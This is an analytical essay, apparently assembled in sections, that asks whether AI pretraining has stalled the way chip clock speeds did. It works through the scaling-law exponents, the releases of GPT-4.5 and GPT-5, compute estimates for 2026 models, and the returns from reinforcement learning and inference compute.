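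Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a decision of this kind. AI companies did not have enough compute to enlarge pretraining while also running experiments and serving customers. OpenAI could have waited another year and released a much larger GPT-5. Under pressure from competitors, it instead released a reasoning model in summer 2025 with less pretraining than its predecessor. According to the article, the constraints behind this choice are now changing, so it may be temporary. Chipmakers, by contrast, have been unable to restore the old growth in clock speed for two decades.

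Engineers who followed supply voltage and power density saw the problem coming, though sceptics are right that the clock-speed curve gave no warning. The equivalent in AI would be to watch the inputs to training as well as the models' scores. *Slowdown After 2028* does this when it estimates that natural text will run out at around the same time as funding stops growing.

Intel gave up Tejas because of heat, an explanation that *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) also gives. Most programs in 2005 could use only one core, and their users would still have welcomed a faster one. Some sceptics also make the chipmakers' choice sound freer than it was by claiming that higher clock speeds had become mostly pointless, because the processor was no longer what slowed computers down.

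Aircraft fit the sceptics' account better. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, so engineers had solved the technical problem. Airlines put only 14 Concordes into service because the aircraft used so much fuel and few passengers could afford the fares. An equivalent in AI would be a much larger model that worked as well as its developer had hoped but cost too much to run. SemiAnalysis says this happened to Claude 3.5 Opus.

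### What the sceptics say about inference compute

Narayanan and colleagues call it premature to declare larger models a dead end, since developers may not have tried every promising idea, such as training on YouTube videos and not just their transcripts. They also accept that inference compute improves results, and expected rapid short-term gains from it.

They doubt that gains from inference compute will resemble the earlier gains from larger models. Enlarging models improved performance across a vast range of subjects without any new ideas. Using more inference compute requires different techniques for different problems and helps most where a correct answer exists and is easy to check. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, did much better than the company's earlier GPT-4o on mathematics and physics exams, slightly better on biology, and hardly any better on English. A model that translates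 badly because it never learned a language's idioms can't work them out by reasoning.

One way to use more inference compute is to generate solutions until a checking program accepts one. Narayanan and colleagues found that if the checker sometimes accepts a wrong answer, performance on a coding task can peak after about ten attempts and then fall. More attempts give the model more chances to produce a wrong answer that passes.

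Their evidence comes from the earliest reasoning models, and some of it is out of date. They reported that these models did badly as agents, which carry out a task over many steps using software tools, but they expected developers to fix this fairly easily. Epoch AI's examples from the following summer include Claude Code, which hands parts of a programming job to other agents. The concern about tasks that are hard to check has lasted longer, and Amodei shares some of it. He told Dwarkesh Patel that models were already applying skills learned on tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them. But when he explained what could still go wrong over ten years, he gave examples of hard-to-check tasks: planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery and writing a novel.

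### Which measure counts as progress

Optimists can always find progress if they wait to see which measure keeps rising and then call it the one that matters. Optimists about chips have a partial defence, because Moore was counting transistors long before clock speeds stalled. But few people outside the industry cared about transistor counts themselves before 2005.

The AI version of the argument is easier to adjust after the fact. Compute from every stage can be added up, but the benefits, such as lower error in predicting text, a higher score in mathematics or a finished piece of software, have no common unit. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* objects that optimists use the reputation of pretraining, whose error fell along a clean curve over many orders of magnitude of compute, to justify forecasts about RL, which has no comparable public curve. Amodei replied to the same objection that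 other companies had published such results for mathematics contests and that Anthropic saw the same pattern more widely. Outsiders can't check the wider claim without the data.

A steady overall trend is also weaker evidence about the future than it looks. Redwood Research argues that AI's straight trend lines are the sum of many hard-won advances, each of which seems like a breakthrough to the people working on it. A new axis of improvement may therefore only keep progress on the old trend rather than speed it up. A lack of promising ideas would be a reason to expect a slowdown, as the lack of a replacement for the silicon transistor was in 2004.

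Sceptics may be tempted to do the opposite and choose a measure that had already lost its importance. By 2004 Intel's long pipelines had made clock speed a poor guide to performance. Airlines had likewise come to care more about fuel use than speed. When such a measure stops rising, it may only mean that manufacturers had found something better to improve.

One way to settle the choice is to ask why people cared about the measure. Buyers valued transistor density and clock speed because they helped computers do useful work, so when one measure reached a limit, chipmakers could improve another that served the same purpose. Tests of AI systems are also imperfect measures of usefulness. A test has a maximum score, its questions may leak into the training data, and some questions are faulty. A model can therefore stop gaining on a test while becoming more useful, and developers who want useful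 systems will look for other ways to improve them.

This is a good reason not to infer the end of progress from a single flat curve. But it doesn't guarantee that another measure will start rising instead, and an argument that accepts any rising measure as a replacement could never be proved wrong. One example used to support that argument, that transistors kept getting cheaper after their density stopped growing at the old rate, is doubtful because their cost had probably levelled off by about 2012.

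Users also want different things, as the owners of web servers and of single-threaded programs did after 2005. The SPEC benchmarks are a fairer test than either extreme because they cover ordinary programs and were in use well before the stall. On those benchmarks, progress continued, but at less than half its former speed. A fair test for AI would likewise be chosen in advance, reflect work users want done, and include the cost.

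Optimists and sceptics now disagree on three questions about AI. The first is whether pretraining stalled at all, which Amodei denies and Clark partly conceded. The second is how much RL and inference compute improve models. If their returns are much poorer than pretraining's were, total compute could keep rising while useful progress slowed. The third is how widely the gains spread. If they stay mostly in mathematics and programming, many users could benefit little, as owners of single-threaded programs benefited little from extra cores after 2005.

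## The case that chips and AI are too unlike to compare

Both readings of the clock-speed stall assume that chips and AI are similar enough to compare. That assumption is open to serious doubt, because chip and AI scaling laws have different origins and describe vastly different returns, and because a single episode in one industry is weak evidence about how technologies behave in general.

### A derived rule and a fitted curve

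Engineers derived Dennard scaling from the physics of transistors. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) used the standard equations for a transistor to show that its threshold voltage and current shrink in step with its dimensions and supply voltage, provided that the concentration of impurities in the silicon rises by the same factor. To check this, the researchers made transistors with gate insulation 1,000 and 200 ångströms thick. When they plotted the smaller transistor's voltages and currents on scales reduced by the same factor of five, its curves looked much the same as the larger one's.

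The derivation also showed that the rule would fail for leakage and wire delay, which did not scale. A wire that is five times shorter, narrower and thinner has five times the resistance and a fifth of the capacitance, so a signal takes as long to cross it as before, even though the transistors at either end switch five times as fast. Dennard and colleagues expected this delay to become significant once wires were about a micrometre wide.

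AI scaling laws came from experiments. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted formulas to the errors of models they had trained. They compared the result to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without describing its molecules, and hoped for a deeper theory that would explain the curves.

Kaplan and colleagues did name a point by which their laws "must break down", but they found it by comparing two fitted curves. They advised developers to put most additional compute into larger models and to add training text only slowly. Following that advice eventually leads to a contradiction, because the compute curve predicts a lower error than the data curve allows for so little text. The curves cross at a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten.

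The advice was wrong. In 2022 DeepMind researchers built a model called Chinchilla and found that most large models of the time had been trained on far too little text for their size, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Developers who add text in step with parameters avoid the contradiction, and they have trained models well past the supposed breaking point. Meta's largest Llama 3 model took about 30.8 million GPU-hours, according to *The Race to Efficiency*. If its chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit rate, the training used about 50 times the compute at which the curves cross.

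Fitted curves also become less reliable the further they extend beyond the data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tests the Chinchilla formula by fitting it to small training runs and using it to predict larger ones. The formula matched the data well when fitted to every run, but its predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the small and large runs grew. The paper proposes a rival formula, so the researchers had a reason to look for faults. But the test is fair, since developers use these curves to plan runs larger than any they have tried.

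One reply is that Moore's law was also only an observation. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in his *Ignite Keynote* (2024) that AI scaling laws are "not physical laws" but observed regularities, like Moore's law. In the same speech he repeated the 18-month doubling time that Moore disowned, and put AI's doubling time at about six months without saying what was doubling. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, had made the comparison in 2022. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), he repeats it and counts Nadella's remark as support. But Nadella went on to present inference compute as a new scaling law, while Marcus concluded that AI needs new ideas.

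The chip precedent includes a law derived from physics, Dennard scaling, and an empirical one, Moore's law. Dennard scaling failed around 2005, while Moore's law continued to hold for transistor counts. A basis in physics therefore doesn't make a trend last longer, but it did let engineers identify supply voltage as the quantity to watch. AI developers have no comparably specific quantity to watch.

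Theorists have begun to fill this gap. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict how quickly a model's error falls with more training text from two measurable properties of the text. One is how fast the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance. The other is how much easier the next token becomes to guess as more of the preceding text is known. Their formula has no adjustable constants, and it closely matched the results of models they trained on simple stories and on Wikipedia articles.

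That theory covers only the case where a shortage of text limits the model. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, study the case where the model is too small, but for a toy model that predicts each token from the one before it. They say first-principles explanations are still limited even in simple settings. Nobody can yet identify the term that will stop scaling in a large commercial model, as Dennard's group did for a transistor.

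### What each improvement costs

Under Dennard's rules, each new generation of chips ran at about 1.4 times the clock speed on the same power. Pretraining has never delivered such a gain. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.05 for the relationship between compute and error, which means that ten times the compute lowers the error by only 11 per cent.

Their formula lets the error fall towards zero, which no model can reach, because a writer could often have chosen several different next words. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the Chinchilla paper, therefore uses a formula with a floor:

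$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $L$ is the error, usually called the loss, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of tokens. No amount of training removes $E$. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, which shrinks as the model and its training text grow.

Training takes about $6ND$ operations, so a developer with a fixed budget who enlarges the model has to cut the text. At the best compromise, $N$ grows with compute as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$ and $D$ as $C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$. Putting these back into the formula makes both reducible terms shrink at the same rate:

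$$L(C) = E + K\,C^{-\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

The 2022 fit gave $\alpha \approx 0.34$ and $\beta \approx 0.28$, so $\kappa$ is about 0.154, and halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute.

Later work has changed these numbers only modestly. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to results from a different collection of web text, assuming that the two exponents were equal, and got 0.353 for both. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also treats the exponents as roughly equal, which means the best ratio of text to parameters hardly changes as compute grows. *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, still gives the 2022 values.

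| Fit | Exponent for compute | Applies to | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.050 | Total loss | About 1,000,000 times |
| 2022 (Chinchilla) | 0.154 | Reducible loss | About 90 times |
| 2023 | 0.176 | Reducible loss | About 51 times |

The later fits have a larger exponent than the 2020 curve, but it applies only to the reducible part of the loss, which is much smaller than the total. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.37 trillion tokens of text, the 2023 fit predicts a loss of about 2.03, of which 1.87 is the floor and only 0.16 is reducible. Using 51 times the compute halves the reducible part, which lowers the total loss by about 4 per cent and raises the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token from about 13 to 14 per cent. The 2020 curve predicts an 18 per cent cut in loss for the same increase in compute.

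A small change in loss may still make a model much more useful. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the distance above the floor could be the more meaningful measure, and that even a slight reduction in it might noticeably improve quality. Marcus makes the opposite point, that predicting words better does not amount to understanding. The arithmetic therefore shows that lowering loss is expensive, but it does not show how much a useful improvement would cost.

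### Who paid for faster chips

Comparing what a chip buyer paid with what an AI developer pays is misleading, because chipmakers had development costs too. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated that keeping transistor counts doubling every two years took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s, with effort measured as the industry's research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. An 18-fold rise over 43 years is about 7 per cent a year, so each doubling took about 14 per cent more effort than the one before.

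Chip progress was therefore cheap only for buyers, and AI users have also benefited from falling prices. Lu cites a finding from Stanford's AI Index that the cost of running a model that matches GPT-3.5 on a broad multiple-choice exam fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024. Processor prices never fell that fast in the years Flamm recorded.

The inputs that developers must supply still grow at very different rates. An industry can absorb a 7 per cent annual increase in research effort for decades, but ten years at the fivefold annual growth of 2020 to 2024 would multiply pretraining compute by almost ten million. No company can cover such an increase simply by spending more. The comparison is inexact, because research effort is a yearly expense that sustains a rate of progress, while pretraining compute is the total for one model.

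### Progress on a fixed budget

*The Race to Efficiency* and Lu's 2026 paper, which have the same author, offer a way to restore the likeness. Suppose that a developer uses the same amount of power every year, and that the compute it gets from each unit of energy doubles $\gamma$ times a year. If the developer starts with one year's worth of compute, $C_0$, the total after $t$ more years is

$$\frac{C(t)}{C_0} = 1 + \frac{2^{\gamma t}-1}{\gamma \ln 2}.$$

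Raising this ratio to the power $-\kappa$ gives the share of the reducible loss that remains. With the 2022 exponent, halving the reducible loss on the same machines takes about 90 years without efficiency gains, about ten years if efficiency doubles every two years (the pace of Moore's law), and three and a half years if it doubles every six months. Lu's chart uses an exponent of 0.063, well below the 2022 and 2023 fits. With that exponent, the halving takes about 29 years at the pace of Moore's law.

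The 2025 version of the model left out the floor. In its main example, cutting the loss from 1.0 to 0.68 takes 3,000 times the compute, or 20 years at the pace of Moore's law. Both losses are far below the floor of 1.87 in the 2023 fit and the 1.7 that Kaplan and colleagues conjectured for natural language. Floors vary with the kind of text and how software splits it into tokens, but the example may describe an improvement that no amount of compute could achieve. Lu's 2026 paper corrects the omission by applying the model only to the loss above the floor.

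With that correction, the model makes AI resemble chips in one way. If efficiency keeps doubling on schedule, the reducible loss eventually falls by a steady percentage each year on a constant budget, much as transistor counts rose by a steady percentage. But the model assumes the doublings without explaining their source. For chips, most of them came from shrinking the transistor. For AI, Lu lists several sources, including better chips, less precise numbers, new model designs and better software. Lu also acknowledges that the field has no agreed pace, and estimates of it depend heavily on the measure used.

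| Measure | Improvement | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to train an image classifier to AlexNet's level, 2012–2019 | 16-month doubling, as Lu reports it | 16 months |
| Energy efficiency of Nvidia's GPUs, K20X to B200 | 1,250-fold in about 12 years | 14 months |
| Energy efficiency of running AI models, according to Nvidia | 45,000-fold in 8 years | 6 months |
| Cost of running a model at GPT-3.5's level | 280-fold in 2 years | 3 months |

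The last row partly reflects smaller models that do the same job, and possibly price competition, so it is weak evidence of what it costs to train a better model. Some of the sources will also run out. For example, a chip designer who has moved from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers can halve the number of bits only twice more, to 2 and then 1.

Under the model, AI progress therefore follows a similar pattern to chip progress but has different causes, so a slowdown could look different. Clock speeds stalled within a few years largely because of one factor, the supply voltage. If AI's efficiency gains come from several independent sources, those gains are more likely to fade one at a time.

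The assumption of constant power doesn't match the past either, because AI companies have been buying more chips and electricity every year. The model better describes what they will need once they can no longer keep buying more.

### One episode as a base rate

Even if chips and AI matched in every respect, the turn to multicore would be only one case and would support only a weak conclusion. After $s$ successes in $n$ trials, and with no other information, a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of success next time as $(s+1)/(n+2)$. If the chip industry's turn counts as a success, the estimate is two-thirds, but anything from 16 to 99 per cent remains plausible. If it counts as a failure, because single-threaded programs never regained their old pace of improvement, the estimate is one-third.

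The obvious remedy is to add more cases, and historians of technology have supplied some. Rebecca Henderson's *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1995) studies optical lithography, the printing of circuits with light. Experts repeatedly forecast the finest line that light could print, and manufacturers repeatedly printed finer ones. Dennard's group was looking past the standard optical method in 1974. Their paper lists electron beams, X-rays and a newer way of projecting patterns with light among the techniques that promised lines five to ten times finer. The group meant to use electron beams eventually, but chipmakers still use descendants of the newer optical method.

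Henderson found that the forecasters had treated as fixed several things that later changed, including the quality of lenses, the materials that record the pattern, and what chipmakers needed from the machines. Clayton Christensen (1992), in *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve*, found something similar in disk drives. Some manufacturers decided that the established type of recording head could not be improved much further and switched to a new one, while others kept improving the old type for years. The apparent limit of the technology was partly a limit of what one firm had managed to do with it.

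These cases seem to favour the optimists, but researchers did not choose them at random. Optical lithography was worth studying because its old age was, in the words of Henderson's subtitle, "unexpectedly long". Suppose 20 of 100 technologies get past their forecast limits. If historians write about ten of those 20 but only five of the 80 that stopped on schedule, two-thirds of the published cases will be successes, although the true rate is one in five. Sceptics also choose their examples by outcome when they cite clock speeds and aircraft. A sound base rate would need a list of technologies drawn up when experts forecast their limits, before anyone knew the result.

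Without such a list, the cases are more useful for understanding what forecasts depend on than for estimating how often they fail. The lithography forecasts depended on lenses and materials, which engineers could improve. The warnings about clock speed were right, and they depended on the thermal voltage $kT/q$, which engineers could change only by cooling the chip. In pretraining, the loss floor $E$ resembles $kT/q$ because it is a property of the text, not the model. Engineers may be able to increase the supply of text and how much a model learns from each page, as they improved the lenses.

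## Whether pretraining stalled as clock speed did

People who say pretraining stalled may mean that the scaling law failed, so larger training runs no longer lower a model's error by as much as the fitted curve predicts. They may mean that the law still holds but the improvement no longer justifies the cost. Or they may mean only that developers were short of chips and for a time used the ones they had for something else. Different evidence would support each claim.

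| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The scaling law failed | Large models have a higher error than a curve fitted to smaller ones predicts |
| The returns stopped justifying the cost | Developers with plenty of chips still choose not to enlarge pretraining |
| Developers paused | Pretraining compute rises again once chips are plentiful and the cheaper ways to improve models run out |

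Companies rarely publish the error of their commercial models, so outsiders can't test the scaling law directly. They have to work from benchmark scores, prices and estimates of compute.

The press reports of late 2024 were largely about value for money. According to Transformer, companies reportedly no longer saw enough return to keep enlarging pretraining so fast, and this was the problem behind the headlines that scaling was dead. Returns could become insufficient even if the scaling law still held. Ord, who still thought the scaling laws might hold, wrote in October 2025 that the scale-up of pretraining had stalled. He complained that adding chips to pretraining had brought far fewer practical benefits since GPT-4 than the industry had expected.

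### GPT-4.5

The main evidence for a stall is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, almost two years after GPT-4. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company was "aiming for another 10x jump" and had to spread the training over several clusters because no single one had enough compute.

GPT-4.5 disappointed many people. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered the model worse at programming than a smaller one from Anthropic, and saw this as a disaster. According to *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026), OpenAI announced within two months that it would retire GPT-4.5, and it shut the model down in July.

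This doesn't show that the scaling law failed. With the Chinchilla exponents of 2022, the law predicts that ten times the compute removes only about 30 per cent of the reducible loss. Earlier GPT generations each used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). An increase of that size removes about half the reducible loss. GPT-4.5's tenfold increase was therefore half a generation's step on a logarithmic scale, but people who had been waiting for GPT-5 compared it with full steps.

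*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, tries to check whether GPT-4.5 kept to the scaling trend seen in Meta's Llama 3 models. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Training methods can't have improved much in so short a time, so the differences between these models mostly reflect their size and compute. tmychow extends the relationship between their pretraining compute and their benchmark scores to predict how far GPT-4.5 should beat GPT-4, and GPT-4.5 did at least that well.

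But OpenAI had almost two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 to improve its methods, so GPT-4.5 should have beaten a prediction based on compute alone. If it only matched the prediction, the extra compute may have contributed less than expected.

A contributor to the discussion of *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead* suggests comparing GPT-4.5 with recent small models instead of with GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, both from Chinese companies, each used about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations in pretraining, 100 to 200 times fewer than GPT-4.5. Adjusting for their more efficient designs narrows the gap to 70 to 140 times, about one GPT generation. This comparison removes most of the age difference between the models, but they come from different companies and were trained on different data. R1 is also a reasoning model, so only Kimi K2 is a fair guide to what pretraining alone can do.

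The evidence that GPT-4.5 was poor value is much better. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which Lockwood compares with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o, the company's mainstream model. Lockwood, who helped support the training of a very large model at Microsoft, uses the prices to estimate GPT-4.5's size. If GPT-4o ran on one server with eight GPUs and both models had the same profit margin, the 15-fold input price implies that GPT-4.5 ran on 15 servers, or 120 GPUs. The 10-fold output price implies only 80 GPUs. Few customers would pay 10 to 15 times as much for a model that a smaller rival could beat at programming.

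Lockwood goes further and says that the scaling laws failed at this point, and that the industry then redefined them to preserve them, as it had done with Moore's law. Lockwood's evidence is about cost and the difficulty of running so many new machines at once. It shows why a company might decide against a larger model, but not that the model's error departed from the curve.

### Running short of text

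A shortage of text could hold pretraining back even if developers had all the chips they wanted. Under the Chinchilla formula, a developer should increase model size and training text roughly in step, so 100 times the compute requires about ten times the text. A developer who has no more text can still enlarge the model, but this shrinks only one of the formula's two reducible terms. When model size and text are optimally balanced, that term accounts for $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ of the reducible loss, or about 45 per cent with the 2022 exponents. The rest depends on the amount of text, so enlarging the model does not reduce it.

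| Increase in compute | Loss removed if model and text both grow | Loss removed if only the model grows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 30% | 25% |
| 100 times | 51% | 36% |
| 1,000 times | 65% | 41% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 45% |

The percentages are shares of the reducible loss. On these figures, a shortage of text has little effect during the first tenfold increase in compute, but it reduces the further gain from the third tenfold increase from 14 per cent of the original loss to 5. The curve would bend gradually. In practice it could bend sooner, because the formula treats all text alike, whereas developers used the books and textbooks first.

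Developers can also train on the same text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that about four passes work almost as well as the same amount of new text. But if compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, the need for text will grow by a factor of about 2.2 a year, and four passes would postpone the shortage by less than two years. After that, developers would need text written by other models, or ways to train models that get more from each page. Epoch AI says a shortage of good pretraining data is one reason its forecast of renewed growth could be wrong.

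### Why OpenAI made GPT-5 with less compute

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI thinks its final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's, which would make it the first GPT model trained with less compute than its predecessor.

Epoch AI's explanation is that developers had found a cheaper way to improve models. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in all later training. New RL methods then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company that had been spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could now get an equally good model by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on later training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark.

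OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have meant more experiments, more training problems and more time than it had. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and some people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

Chips were scarce as well. If OpenAI had kept to its hundredfold steps, GPT-5 would have needed about $10^{27}$ operations of pretraining. By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and such a run would have occupied at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for about three months. He told Transformer that this would have been "pretty irresponsible", given the company's other needs. According to press reports used in Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, which developers use to settle on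 a training method before they commit to an expensive run.

This evidence fits a pause in pretraining growth, but it fits pretraining being poor value nearly as well, since a company short of chips gives up whatever use of them pays least. The two claims differ over how long scaling up later training remains the cheaper alternative. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase the compute for later training tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of pretraining compute, it would catch up in eight months. Tripling it would then cost about as much as tripling pretraining, so it would no longer be the cheaper option. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. You expected the first pretraining run of $10^{27}$ operations in 2027.

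Lockwood made roughly the opposite forecast in 2026, writing that AI no longer needs bigger supercomputers to build better models. Lockwood argued that companies were still finishing enormous ones mostly because they had committed the money years earlier. Microsoft bought the site for its Fairwater supercomputer in Wisconsin in 2023, when GPT-4 was new and scaling alone looked like the way to improve models.

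### The models of 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) describes "a striking leap" in benchmark scores. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, expected larger or better pretraining to account for much of the gain. He guessed from Anthropic's overall supply of compute that training the model had taken about $10^{27}$ operations. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, notes that this figure roughly matches the long-run trend in training compute. It also cites leaked information that Mythos belongs to a new tier of models larger than Anthropic's Opus series, but it found no reliable compute estimates for recent models.

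Other outsiders guess a model's size from the memory of the machines that probably serve it, since the parameters have to fit there. One guess, in the discussion of *My picture of the present in AI*, gives Mythos about 10 trillion parameters, Opus 4 about 3 trillion, and GPT-5 between 300 billion and 900 billion. These figures show how much the hardware could hold, and the models may be smaller. If the figures are even roughly right, though, Anthropic did return to larger models.

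OpenAI followed with GPT-6 Astra in September. The company said it had built the model on its largest-ever training run, with more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026). OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits large investments in pretraining, RL and alignment (training a model to act as its users intend), but doesn't say how the company divided the compute among them. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer asked whether Astra was a new pretrained model. Brockman replied that OpenAI was not discussing internal details, and added that much of the compute had gone into safety and alignment.

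Estimating a training run's compute requires its length as well as the number of GPUs. If 100,000 GPUs can each do $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ 16-bit operations a second, about right for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and the run achieves 40 per cent of that, together they do $10^{20}$ operations a second. That comes to about $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations in ten days and $8 \times 10^{26}$ in 90. Short runs are plausible. Lockwood concluded from data on a couple of dozen commercial training runs that developers now often prefer training medium-sized models for hours or days to training huge ones for months.

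If "largest" refers to compute, Astra's run exceeded GPT-4.5's, and Epoch AI's forecast was right about training as a whole. But pretraining may not have grown. GPT-4 reportedly trained on 25,000 older GPUs for 90 to 100 days, which implies about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, so GPT-4.5 took about $2 \times 10^{26}$. If Astra took $8 \times 10^{26}$ and OpenAI spent three-quarters of that on RL and alignment, its pretraining took the remaining $2 \times 10^{26}$ and was no larger than GPT-4.5's.

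There is no reliable public estimate of training compute for the leading closed models of 2026, including Claude Mythos and Fable, Gemini 4 and GPT-6 Astra, or of pretraining compute for Gemini 3, from late 2025. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists as known is still xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. Greenblatt's figure for Mythos would be twice that, but it is a guess. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the compute that five large developers use for research, training and inference, but readers cannot work out the size of one pretraining run from a developer's total.

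### Largest models and best models

The largest training runs kept growing up to 2025. Grok 4, released 28 months after GPT-4, used about 25 times as much compute, which amounts to roughly fourfold growth a year. That is close to the fivefold annual growth since 2020 that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still reported in November 2026. But Epoch AI estimates that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute.

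Grok 4's reception supports those who doubt the value of size. According to Transformer, reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI's training methods lagged behind its rivals'. If so, Grok 4's size made up for weaker methods. A developer can therefore buy more compute and still not lead, but this example can't show what the same compute would have achieved with better training methods.

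After 2005, an ordinary desktop processor running at 8 or 10 GHz would have given off too much heat, so no manufacturer sold one for customers to find disappointing, as would have been needed for an equivalent of Grok 4. AI developers could still build larger models but often chose not to.

### What a lasting stall would look like

Clock speeds have less than doubled in two decades, even though chipmakers had ample money and transistors kept improving. The slowdown has lasted too long to be a temporary pause. This was not yet clear in 2004, when an Intel spokesperson described the cancellation of Tejas as reprioritising resources, much as AI analysts now describe the making of GPT-5. The description was accurate, but clock speeds never returned to their earlier rate of growth.

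Two years is too short to apply the same test to pretraining, and the chip shortage has only recently eased. xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 GPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At 40 per cent of peak speed, it could complete $10^{27}$ operations in under three weeks. If a developer with such a machine keeps its pretraining runs well below that size, it is doing so because of what it thinks larger runs are worth, not because it lacks chips.

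The leading companies can also afford further growth for now. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that spending on compute grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, and each dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.5 times as much performance as a year earlier. Together, these rates increase Anthropic's compute about sixfold a year and OpenAI's about 4.5-fold. A company could then enlarge its biggest training run about fivefold every year without devoting a much larger share of its compute to it, as long as spending keeps rising. The industry as a whole can't sustain that pace for long, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year.

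Little growth in pretraining during 2027 would not prove much about whether it had paused or stalled. Epoch AI expected no data centre to be much larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027, with a return to the earlier trend around the start of 2028, according to its posts in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. If developers use the machines of 2028 for pretraining runs several times larger than any before, pretraining will have resumed its growth, which clock speed never did. If they have the machines and the text but still leave pretraining near its 2025 level for several more years, it will closely resemble clock speed, whether or not the scaling law still holds.

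## Whether reinforcement learning and inference compute pay as well as pretraining did

If pretraining compute stays near its 2025 level, developers can use more compute to improve models only through RL or inference. According to the most detailed public estimates, a tenfold increase in either one improves models less than a tenfold increase in pretraining did. Improving models through RL has still taken relatively little additional compute, because developers started with so little RL. AI systems have improved at least as fast since the shift to RL and inference as before it, whereas ordinary programs improved more slowly after 2005.

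### The o1 chart

With o1 in September 2024, OpenAI published two plots of the model's score on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, against compute on a logarithmic axis. One shows the effect of increasing compute for RL, and the other the effect of increasing compute for inference. In each, the points lie close to a straight line, so every tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of percentage points.

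OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a preprint of November 2025, infers that each panel covers a 100-fold increase, and a later version of the chart with labelled axes confirms this. Over that range, more inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, or 30 points for each tenfold step. More RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent, which Ord treats as half the slope, or 15 points a step. The number of tenfold steps needed to get from 20 to 80 per cent is therefore

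$$\frac{80-20}{30} = 2 \ \text{ for inference}, \qquad \frac{80-20}{15} = 4 \ \text{ for RL}.$$

Two steps are a 100-fold increase and four are a 10,000-fold increase. Small errors in reading the chart change the result a lot. A rise from 33 to 66 per cent over two steps is exactly 16.5 points a step, which gives an increase of about 4,300-fold instead of 10,000-fold.

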